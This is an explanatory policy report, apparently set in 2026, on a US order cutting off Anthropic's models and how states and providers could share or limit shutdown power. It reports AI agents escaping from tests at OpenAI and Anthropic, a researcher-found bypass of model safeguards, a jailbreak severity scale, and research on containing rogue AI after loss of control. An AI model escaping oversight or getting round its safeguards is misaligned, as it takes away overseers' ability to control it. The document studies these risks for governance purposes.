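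Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposes pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, so if the pool's members owned half of the rest and contributed every chip, they would have about 5%. They would also still buy most of their advanced chips from American designers, who need licences to sell them.

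Pooling could still reduce exposure. Washington can block future chip shipments, but it can't easily switch off chips already running in Finland, so a pool would have months or years to adjust, whereas Anthropic's customers had an evening. A consortium could also aim for a model good enough to keep services going, which is easier than matching Mythos. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, favours smaller and more efficient models for a similar reason. She asks whether a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost of an all-out race.

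### Buying a promise

Röttger would rather secure access to American models. He suggests contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats of trade retaliation.

No contract with Anthropic would have kept Fable running in June, because a company can't lawfully keep a promise its government forbids. A contract could still guarantee refunds or an older substitute model. It would help most when the company itself decides to refuse access. In September, Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its new Mythos 5.1 for testing, although similar American organisations had received it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. A written right to test new models would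 have given the institute a contractual claim to access.

A country that wants protection from a US order needs a commitment from the US government. EU officials asked for one in the summer but did not get it. Even a treaty may not be enough. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the US embargo on Nicaragua breached a treaty between the two countries, but the United States ignored the judgment and kept the embargo until 1990.

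The threat of retaliation may be a better guarantee. Several allies make things that American AI companies need, including Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. But withholding those machines would also hurt the Netherlands and every other country that buys chips, so few governments would do it over an 18-day outage. The threat might prevent a long and deliberate exclusion, but it would have done little on the evening of 12 June.

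### Open-weight models and what companies bought

The quickest protection against a sudden cut-off is a copy of an open-weight model, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, on the user's own machines. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Such models would cover most office work and programming, but not the hardest cyber-defence work, for which ENISA wanted Mythos.

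If a developer stops publishing new weights, a downloaded copy still works, but it also falls further behind newer models every month. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to keep giving their weights away, and thinks Europe needs several developers of its own. Open weights are therefore better as a backup than as a permanent plan, unless Europeans also learn to improve the models themselves.

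Companies were less alarmed than politicians. Francesca Musiani, who studies internet governance at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses put performance and quick adoption ahead of sovereignty. SAP, Germany's largest software company, wrote in June that fully localised infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Thales and Telefónica had signed cloud agreements with Google.

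This is decent evidence of what companies preferred, but it shows little about how the order changed their minds. The Google deals date from May, and Raconteur published its article while Fable was still offline. Large companies sign multi-year cloud contracts, so even a very worried one might not have switched by the autumn.

Security agencies have moved faster. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French firm, and its German counterpart has also changed suppliers. These contracts cover data analysis, not frontier models, but they suggest governments will accept some inconvenience where a cut-off would do the most harm.

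Some large companies already spread their risk by using models from several countries. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. For a manufacturer, having a substitute model probably reduces exposure more per euro than any measure in the Commission's package, provided that the substitute isn't also American and that the company has tested its software on it beforehand.

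## How could states share the power to shut a model down?

In June 2026, one US department decided how dangerous Anthropic's models were, who should be denied access to them and when they could return. Governments that wanted to make such decisions together would need to agree on a procedure in advance, because they could not negotiate one in the hours after a dangerous flaw comes to light.

### What the states would have to settle

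States would need to agree on what evidence justifies an emergency shutdown. Lutnick applied no published threshold, so another government could have read the same Amazon report and reasonably done nothing. States would also need to agree on who can order a shutdown (one official, a majority of members or all members together) and how much of the model it would cover. If a provider can block a model's dangerous abilities and leave the rest running, shutting down the whole model is hard to defend.

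Other governments need notice as well. Their hospitals and security agencies may have to switch to a substitute, and their testers may know something that would change the decision.

An order also needs an end date and a rule about who may restart the model. When opinion is divided, whether the order expires by default can matter more than the original vote. If it lapses after a week, the states that want the model kept off have to win another vote, but if it runs until someone lifts it, the states that want the model back have to win one.

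An agreement about American models would require the United States, as the home state, to promise to stop a model when enough other members asked, and not to stop one for long unless they had. The second promise would probably be much harder to make, because the Commerce Department can already act alone and a president who expects an imminent attack is unlikely to wait for other governments.

### How many states should have to agree?

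Suppose five states assess every worrying report about a model. Each state recognises a real emergency 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless reports. The figures are invented, and for now the states judge independently.

If any one of the five states can order a shutdown, the model stays on in a real emergency only when all five miss it, which happens with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But one state's mistake is then enough to shut down a harmless model, and the chance that at least one state makes that mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

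If three states must agree, and *p* is the chance that any one of them raises the alarm, the chance of a shutdown is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This comes to 94.2% when *p* is 0.8, so the group misses 5.8% of real emergencies, and to 0.12% when *p* is 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that one report in a hundred is a real emergency.

| Who must agree | Real emergencies missed | Harmless reports that lead to a shutdown | Shutdowns that respond to a real emergency |
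|---|---|---|---|
| One state, acting alone | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 23% | 4% |
| Any two of five | 0.7% | 2.3% | 31% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.12% | 89% |
| All five | 67% | Almost none | Almost all |

Requiring two or three of five states to agree on a shutdown leads to fewer wrongful shutdowns and fewer missed ones than letting a single state decide. This is a reason to share the power even if one doesn't care whether foreigners get a say. Requiring unanimity works poorly in emergencies because one doubtful state can block the other four.

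On these figures, requiring two votes is better than requiring three only if missing a real emergency does more than about 40 times as much harm as a mistaken shutdown. That is probably not true of a bypass that exposes office software, but it could easily be true of one that helps people attack power grids.

### Shared evidence and lost time

Voting helps when the states make different mistakes. If all five read the same laboratory report, they will tend to be right or wrong together. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rates return to those of a single state, 20% and 5%, under any voting rule.

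Suppose instead that the five rely on a single shared report half the time and judge independently the other half. Under the three-vote rule, false alarms rise to

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.12% ≈ 2.6%,

more than twenty times the earlier figure, and misses rise from 5.8% to 12.9%.

If Washington had asked four allies for their views on the afternoon of the June order, most would have had little to go on except Amazon's report and the American interpretation of it. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute had tested Fable itself. A state adds most to a vote when its own specialists have examined the model before the emergency, which requires the developer to give them access.

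Requiring more states to agree also delays a shutdown. Suppose the five states recognise an emergency after 4, 8, 16, 30 and 60 hours. The model stops after 4 hours if any one of them can act, after 16 hours if three must agree, and after 60 hours if all five must.

One way around this is to let any member order a model stopped for 72 hours, with the model restarting afterward unless three members vote to extend the stop. The group would then react quickly to nearly every real emergency, and only about one harmless report in 860 would lead to a long shutdown. Twenty harmless reports a year would still cause four or five needless three-day shutdowns, so the members might want to limit how many stops each can order. In about 6% of real emergencies, the model would also restart too early unless the members learned more during the stop.

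### How regulators grounded the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators stopped the Boeing 737 MAX from flying worldwide without holding a vote. Two of the aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. On the day the EU acted, the FAA said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, after officials saw satellite tracking data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike. The FAA followed within hours, citing similar data and evidence from the crash site.

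Each country controls its own airspace under the Chicago Convention of 1944, so none of them needed permission from Boeing's home state. International rules had also settled who would investigate. Ethiopia led the inquiry because the second aircraft crashed there. American officials took part, and French specialists read the flight recorders.

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Canada and the EU followed in January 2021 and China in December 2021, although Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Canada and the EU also let pilots silence a false stall warning, a step the American directive did not include.

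The MAX case supports giving more than one state the power to act, since the FAA, the home regulator, was among the last to ground the plane. It also shows how regulators can make the same mistake. Nearly all of them missed the flaw because foreign regulators had relied largely on the FAA's certification, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. The groundings probably weren't independent either, because each one made it more awkward for the remaining regulators to let the plane fly.

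A market state can deal with an AI model in much the same way if the model endangers its own users. If a medical chatbot starts giving lethal advice, France can protect French patients by having it blocked in France, and can lift the block when French officials are satisfied.

The comparison fails when the danger is an attacker abroad. Keeping the MAX out of French airspace protected the people below, but blocking a hacking model in France would not stop someone in another country from using it against a French hospital. Market states need the home state's cooperation to guard against such attacks. The evidence is also harder to interpret. Regulators in 2019 had two crashes as evidence and fewer than 400 aircraft to ground, whereas officials in June 2026 had a disputed report about possible misuse.

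### A common scale for bypasses

Anthropic and its partners began drafting their severity scale for jailbreaks partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The draft that Anthropic later published covers hacking only and scores a bypass on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique unlocks.
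- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors can use their judgement to raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. A bypass with no capability gain is CJS-0, however easy it is to find.

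Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this reasoning, the technique in Amazon's report would probably have been rated CJS-0, since other available models could do the same work. Governments using the scale in June would then have had no trigger unless they chose to raise the level. The rule deserves a little suspicion, because Anthropic wrote it just after a dispute in which it would have helped the company. It still makes sense, because a shutdown achieves little when equivalent models remain available. The partial bypass that British testers reported on 9 June might have scored higher, especially for breadth.

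The scale would need more work before it could trigger a shared shutdown. Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations immediately for the worst bypasses, but the draft does not set a level at which a model should go offline. It also matters who does the scoring. FAR.AI is a non-profit that tests models for many developers. Its head, Gleave, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to its reports but dispute the severity and set their own timetables for repairs. A government that relied on the developer's score would be letting the developer decide whether to shut down its own product.

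The scale also does not cover a model that causes harm on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* could complement the scale with its graded levels for that danger. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures no longer work and containment options are limited. A shutdown agreement would have to set its trigger at a lower level, because a shutdown order might have no effect by level 5.

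Anthropic calls its scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. When governments and AI companies met in Paris in November, they agreed only that aligning how they classify incidents would be valuable, so they evidently had no common scale by then.

### Plans for a loss of control

A year before the June order, the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no clear threshold at which an AI system escaping human oversight should set off an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures. It also acknowledges that containment may fail if a system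 gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Most research concerns how to prevent such an escape. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, proposes a framework for what to do after one has begun. Responders would contain the system and neutralise the threat, while governments would reduce the damage by preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand. China may be ahead in preparing the institutions. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats the country's unified emergency-response framework, in use since the early 2000s, as a foundation for handling AI disasters.

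In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack proved essential to shaping an international response. A shared shutdown would also depend on this, because members can't vote to stop a model until they know which one it is and whose territory it runs on.

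If no provider can switch the system off, the remaining choices are drastic. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined shutting down the internet worldwide, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue system. He chose these partly because a single state could in principle carry them out quickly. Shutting down the internet would make it much harder for governments to consult one another, so they would need to consult beforehand.

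Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a gentler arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies other developers, who pause similar work. They resume once they have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement.

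Coordinated pausing has an advantage over a shutdown of one company's model, because a developer that stops doesn't automatically lose ground to the rest. But Alaga and Schuett warned that competitors who agree to stop work together may break competition law, and that evaluations were still immature. The scheme also deals mainly with research and new releases, so it would need additions to cover a model that millions of people already use.

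### What a treaty might look like

Several groups have drafted treaties to stop dangerous AI development altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The most useful draft for a shared shutdown is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

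The draft bans training new models with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval for training runs above 10²². An executive council, whose only members at first are the two leading powers, decides by consensus. A technical body does the daily work under a director-general. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can tighten the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The same arrangement of immediate action and a later vote would suit an emergency shutdown.

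The draft also requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council orders an inspection, the country concerned must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Countries may take "protective actions" against a dangerous project, from sabotage by hacking to military strikes, though outside an emergency they must try milder measures first. A country that takes such action must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

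The council's consensus rule is a serious weakness, because either power could block an inspection of itself. If the United States and China were as accurate as the invented states above, they would both recognise only 64% of real emergencies, and the rule would block action on the other 36%. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

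They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. A bigger problem here is that the draft limits the training of new models but leaves existing ones running. They say controls on inference would have to be more invasive. The treaty is therefore meant to prevent a more dangerous successor to Fable, and it would do little to help officials who learn that somebody has bypassed Fable's safeguards.

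### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments took several steps that autumn, most of which would help them warn one another. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they wanted compulsory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models.

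Four days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned a November dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements match closely, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The Chinese statement gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree* (2026)).

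The channel could still be valuable. If agents running on Chinese servers attacked American banks, the United States could ask China whether it knew about them and could stop them. That might settle who was responsible, which troubled the players in RAND's exercise. But a hotline gives neither side authority over the other's models. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

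The Paris Call of 9 November deals more directly with shutdowns. The developers who signed it promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Existing laws cover those stages poorly, so the promise is useful even though nobody can enforce it. Companies and governments also called rapid alert systems essential, but they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help them share information about serious incidents. The Call does not specify who could order a shutdown, how long it would last or who could end it.

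Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Early reports counted six. The others probably joined later, since the declaration stays open to new signatories, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting and that a French safety group complained the text was too weak. Without the United States and China, the signatories include hardly any government that could order a leading model withdrawn worldwide.

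On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That is fast for a treaty, though AI can change a lot in a year, and Guterres has no power to enforce the deadline.

A smaller group of states could act faster than the existing export-control groups. The German Marshall Fund argues that those groups are too large and slow, because they decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists. It proposes a transatlantic working group that would settle disputes over access to AI before they escalate. This group could start with the easiest part of a shared procedure, a promise by Washington to warn its allies before a shutdown or within hours after it.

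### Would other states accept an American switch?

Governments seldom announce what they would accept, so any answer is an inference. The events of June probably made other states more interested in having an emergency procedure and less willing to leave it to Washington. The leaders who called for binding measures in September looked to a UN-backed institution, and many European politicians had already concluded that Europe was too dependent on the United States.

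The demand for binding rules is weak evidence of the June order's effect, however, because AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer, and those incidents alone could explain the demand. Some trust also survived, as the German Marshall Fund reports that European and American cyber specialists still worked well together after years of joint operations. Governments that keep using American models also accept in practice that the United States can shut those models down, whether or not they approve.

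Britain or Japan might well accept a shutdown switch controlled by the United States if it came with prompt notice, a short time limit and a right to present their own test results. China almost certainly would not accept a switch that only the United States could use.

The United States has its own reason to share the power to shut models down, because it has no such power over Chinese developers. If each member state agreed to stop its own companies' models when enough other members asked, the United States would gain some influence over Chinese models and China would gain some over American ones. The exchange would be uneven, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and China could stop only the hosted versions and future releases of those.

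## How could a service limit an order to the people it names?

Governments may need years to agree on shared shutdowns, if they ever do. Meanwhile, a provider can limit the damage from the next order through segmentation, which means building a service so that access can change for one place, group or function without changing for everyone else. Segmentation protects people the order doesn't name, but it does very little for those named and may leave them worse off.

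Anthropic had no such design ready for the June order. Most of the parts exist, but mainly in cloud services that companies built for other purposes, such as handling military data or reassuring European governments.

### Proving one fact about a user

To obey an order about nationality or residence, a provider has to know which of these facts apply to each user. It can check documents when someone opens an account and record the result as an attribute, such as "US citizen" or "lives in France". When an order arrives, the provider can filter accounts by that attribute within minutes.

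The provider doesn't have to see the document. OpenAI guesses users' ages from their behaviour, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age by uploading an ID and taking a live selfie. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult. With a similar check, a provider could learn only that someone is a US citizen.

Digital credentials can prove a person's nationality without a company that examines documents. A passport office scrambles each fact about her separately, using a random number for each, then signs the whole set and sends it to her phone. When she needs to prove her nationality, her phone sends the provider the signed set, along with that fact and its random number. The provider repeats the scrambling and checks that the result is in the signed set, without learning her name or birthday. EU countries are due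 to offer digital wallets by the end of 2026, and the identity data in them include nationality.

The signature is the same every time, so two services could compare records and recognise her. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the provider that she has a valid signature without showing it. But if the provider can't link one proof to another, an American could lend her signature to a thousand foreigners. One remedy is for the phone to create a different pseudonym for each service and reuse it every time she visits. OpenAI has a cruder rule against lending on its developer platform. Huxiu reports that one document can verify only one organisation there every 90 days, so someone who wanted 1,000 such accounts within a year would need at least 200 documents.

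Proof of nationality works better for an order that admits only citizens than for one that bars citizens of a particular country. A passport shows that its holder has one nationality but doesn't rule out others, so a dual citizen can show the passport that isn't barred. The June order also admitted permanent residents and refugees, and few everyday credentials record either status.

Much of the burden falls on people whose checks go wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes November posts from Claude users. Some said they had passed a check with a Chinese passport and later lost their accounts, while others said they had kept theirs. Anthropic's rules don't depend on nationality, so the checks may have turned up something else about the people who lost access, or Anthropic may have applied its rules unevenly. There are too few posts to tell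 which.

### Lists of approved organisations

Lutnick's letter of 26 June showed that a provider can easily follow an order that names organisations, and that such a list can replace an order based on nationality if the government agrees.

Lists require little work from the provider, but they disadvantage anyone too small for officials to have heard of. A government that writes the list also decides which companies get the best tools.

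A provider could make lists more useful by preparing them before an order. It could ask business customers which of their staff are citizens or permanent residents, and issue those people separate access keys. If an order came, the provider would disable the other keys. This would work much better for a bank with a personnel department than for a start-up that sells a chatbot to people it doesn't know.

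### Servers in one region

Some customers can already choose where a model runs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes three settings in *Regional availability by models*: it can process a request in one chosen region, anywhere within a larger area such as the EU, or anywhere in the world.

Customers have the fewest routing options for the most capable models. AWS can keep Claude Opus 5.5 requests within Europe, but European customers can reach Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only through worldwide routing. AWS runs DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, entirely within its London or Stockholm region.

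Customers who buy directly from Anthropic can enforce its US-only setting. An administrator can limit a group of projects to US servers, and Anthropic then rejects any request that asks for another location. A business with the right contract can switch its whole organisation to US servers. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* says the change should take effect almost immediately. The switch does not control where connected services such as Slack process data.

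Engineers call this pinned routing. It would satisfy an order about where a model or its data may be located. It would also let a provider stop or alter the European service while the American one kept running, which could help if the EU recalled a model. It would not satisfy an order about users' nationality, because a server in Ohio can answer people of any nationality.

Running separate services for each region costs more mainly because chips sit idle. Suppose American and European users each need 100 units of computing power at their busiest hour, when the other group needs only 50. A shared service needs 150 units, while two separate ones need 200, a third more. Anthropic charges $11 rather than $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Mythos 5.1 for US-only processing, according to its price list.

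### Staff of one nationality

AWS GovCloud (US) is an isolated part of Amazon's cloud for American government data and other regulated work. According to AWS's *Getting started*, US citizens operate it and only US persons, broadly citizens and permanent residents, may hold account credentials. This solves a problem Anthropic had in June, when the order covered some of the engineers who ran its models.

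But Amazon doesn't check who uses the software its customers run on GovCloud. According to AWS's *Maintaining U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) Compliance*, the account owner must be a US person, but those users need not be. Customers have to keep out anyone the law bars. AWS also maintains that it isn't the exporter of customers' data under these rules. So GovCloud works because the law puts much of the duty on customers, whereas Lutnick's letter put it on Anthropic.

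A separate cloud tends to get models late. Other customers already had Opus 4.8 when the June order arrived, but AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) reported that it reached GovCloud only in late July, together with Claude Sonnet 5. AWS lists Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, but not Fable 5. If Commerce repeated the June order against Fable 5.1, AWS could probably keep the GovCloud version running for customers who vouched for their users. Anthropic's foreign staff might still be unable to help repair it.

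Running a second operation takes a lot of people. Keeping one job staffed around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time workers before allowing for holidays and illness. Twenty such jobs would need at least 84 people, all of the right nationality. Hiring by citizenship can also break discrimination law when no rule requires it.

### A weaker model, or one function fewer

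A provider can switch a user to an older model instead of refusing them, as Fable 5 already does with blocked requests. Anthropic could give Fable to users who have proved their status and Opus 4.8 to everyone else until they do.

Switching to an older model would soften the effect of almost any order, unless the government considers that model dangerous too. But a program that worked well with Fable may fail with Opus. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers and their testing rules before they switch. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, recommends backups across several models but admits they may be "costly and inefficient".

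A provider could instead remove a function for all users. Some providers already sell the riskiest abilities separately. AWS's *Anthropic*, a guide to the Claude models it carries, lists Fable 5.1 for coding and office work and Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and life sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber is available through AWS only in Ohio and one government region, while the general GPT-5.6 is available in most of the world. If an order banned AI cybersecurity work, the provider could withdraw the specialized model and tighten the filters on the general one.

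Those filters make mistakes. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attempt at hacking, and a filter catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. For every 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven blocked requests are harmless. Many of these will come from defenders, whose work looks most like an attacker's. Good filters also take effort. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved enough staff to double the team working on its safeguards.

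A function switch is otherwise the least intrusive of these designs, because the provider checks what people ask for, not who they are. It also comes closest to addressing what seems to have worried US officials in June. But it would satisfy them only if they trusted the filter, and the Amazon researchers had just found a way around one.

### A local operator or trustee

Microsoft tried putting a German company between itself and its German customers. In 2016 it launched Microsoft Cloud Germany, which offered the Azure cloud from data centres in Magdeburg and Frankfurt. According to Microsoft, T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, acted as a trustee that controlled access to customer data. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* calls the service "physically isolated". An engineer's account, geco2's *Azure Germany Learning* (2019), adds that the service's network and management systems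 were completely disconnected from the rest of Azure.

MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model* reported that Microsoft stopped taking new customers for its German trustee service in 2018 and stopped adding new services to it. Microsoft's next German data centres had no trustee, according to Cherry (2018) in *Microsoft to Control Future Data Centers in Germany*. Microsoft has since closed the trustee service.

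Nextcloud, a German company that sells a rival product, blames high prices and weak performance. It cites the newspaper Handelsblatt, whose sources put Microsoft's losses at more than €100 million. Nextcloud has an incentive to repeat such figures, but its explanation is plausible because a disconnected cloud has far fewer customers to pay for its own staff and equipment.

Amazon has built something similar without an outside trustee. It announced its European Sovereign Cloud in October 2023 (Amazon, 2023) and opened it in Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion, according to *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026). EU residents run the service, and AWS is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Customers need new accounts, which don't work with the rest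 of AWS.

Amazon designed the service to keep running "indefinitely" if it loses contact with the rest of the world. Authorised staff in Europe can get a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. But Amazon owns the service's parent company and employs three of the five members of the service's advisory board. Nobody has tested whether its German managers would defy an order from their American owner.

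The sovereign region also lacks frontier models. AWS's model list shows Amazon's own Nova Pro and Nova Lite there, but no Claude or GPT model. For now, a hospital that moves there to keep a US government order from cutting off those models would have to stop using them.

A local operator helps a service comply with orders from the host country, such as a demand that Europeans control European data. It could also prevent American engineers from accessing customers' files. It would not satisfy a US order to stop serving Europeans, which is partly why European customers want one.

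### Weights in sealed hardware

A developer will hesitate to let a trustee hold its model's weights, but sealed hardware could make the weights harder to copy. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to a data centre abroad. A chip there produces a signed statement of what software it is running. If the statement is acceptable, a key server releases the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights in protected memory that the data centre's owner cannot read. Some of Nvidia's AI chips already support this method, called confidential computing.

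Whoever runs the key server decides which copies of the model can run. If the chips have to renew their keys every day with the developer's server in San Francisco, the developer can stop the copies in one country within a day and leave the others running. That would satisfy a US order against a country, but it would not protect Europe from such an order. If a German trustee holds the keys instead, the model can keep running despite the order, but the developer loses control of its product.

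The seal isn't perfect either. In 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secrets from this kind of protected hardware. The attack requires physical access, which the country hosting the data centre can get.

### What weak encryption left behind

Separate editions have worked poorly in the past. In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of encryption that companies could export. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered an edition with strong encryption to Americans and one with weaker encryption to everyone else.

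The strong edition used 128-bit keys, while the export edition effectively used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try one by one. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke an export-grade message in eight days with about 120 workstations. Americans had to confirm that they were entitled to the strong edition, and many didn't bother, so they used the weak one too.

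The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many web servers kept accepting the old export keys so that old browsers would still work. In 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the same network changed a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server sent a weak key, and a bug made many modern browsers accept it even though they had requested a strong one. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing power. When the researchers checked, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

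Attackers look for the weakest edition of an AI model still running, so a provider with separate models for the United States, Europe and government customers has to apply each repair to all of them. A region that receives new models six weeks late may also receive new safeguards late. A provider can at least switch off an old hosted edition completely, which nobody could do with export encryption already installed on millions of computers.

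### One provider, four orders

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 5 million of whom are citizens of country X. The provider's home state sends it four orders in turn: block country X, block citizens of X wherever they live, stop all cybersecurity work, and stop everything. Under the shared design, the provider, like Anthropic in June, has one worldwide service and knows nobody's nationality. Under the segmented design, it has regional servers, proven user attributes for many accounts, a separate cybersecurity edition, and an older model that customers have tested as a backup.

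| Order | Narrowest response, shared design | Time | Narrowest response, segmented design | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block country X | Refuse internet addresses and payment cards from X | Hours | The same, and also refuse accounts with a proven home in X | Minutes |
| Block citizens of X | Withdraw the model from everyone, then readmit approved customers | Hours, then days or weeks | Refuse proven citizens of X and give unproven users the older model | Under an hour |
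| Block cybersecurity work | Widen the existing filter, then train a more precise one | Hours, then two to three weeks | Close the cybersecurity edition and widen the filter on the general one | Minutes, then hours |
| Stop everything | Close the one service | Minutes to hours | Stop every region and confirm that each has obeyed | Hours, or longer if a local operator refuses |

The times are estimates, with some support from real events. OpenAI blocked Italy on the day the regulator announced its order. Anthropic withdrew its models in less than five hours and had a new filter ready 18 days after the June order. The segmented times assume that the provider has rehearsed.

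The second order shows the largest difference. Under the shared design, all 95 million permitted users lose the model. If 60% of them have already proved their nationality, the segmented design leaves 57 million unaffected, and the other 38 million drop to the older model until they prove theirs. The size of this improvement depends on how many users proved their nationality before the order gave them a reason to.

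For the fourth order, the shared design is better. It has one thing to switch off, and nobody has to telephone Brandenburg.

### Why a server in Germany may not escape a US order

US export rules generally cover American software and technology anywhere in the world. If the Commerce Department controls a model's weights, a copy sent from California to Frankfurt is still under US control. Sending that copy on to Zurich is a re-export, and giving it to another company in Frankfurt is an in-country transfer. Showing the weights to a Swiss engineer in Frankfurt may count as a deemed re-export.

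Lutnick's June letters used these terms. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, he relaxed the order for the listed organisations, writing that they no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5. Until then, if the order was lawful, one German company would have needed a licence to pass the model to another.

Setting up a German subsidiary doesn't remove this problem, because in the American view the duty still applies to the weights. The US government can also punish the parent company. A German court might order the subsidiary to continue, as a Dutch court did during the gas pipeline dispute of 1982, but then the company would have to break one country's law or the other's.

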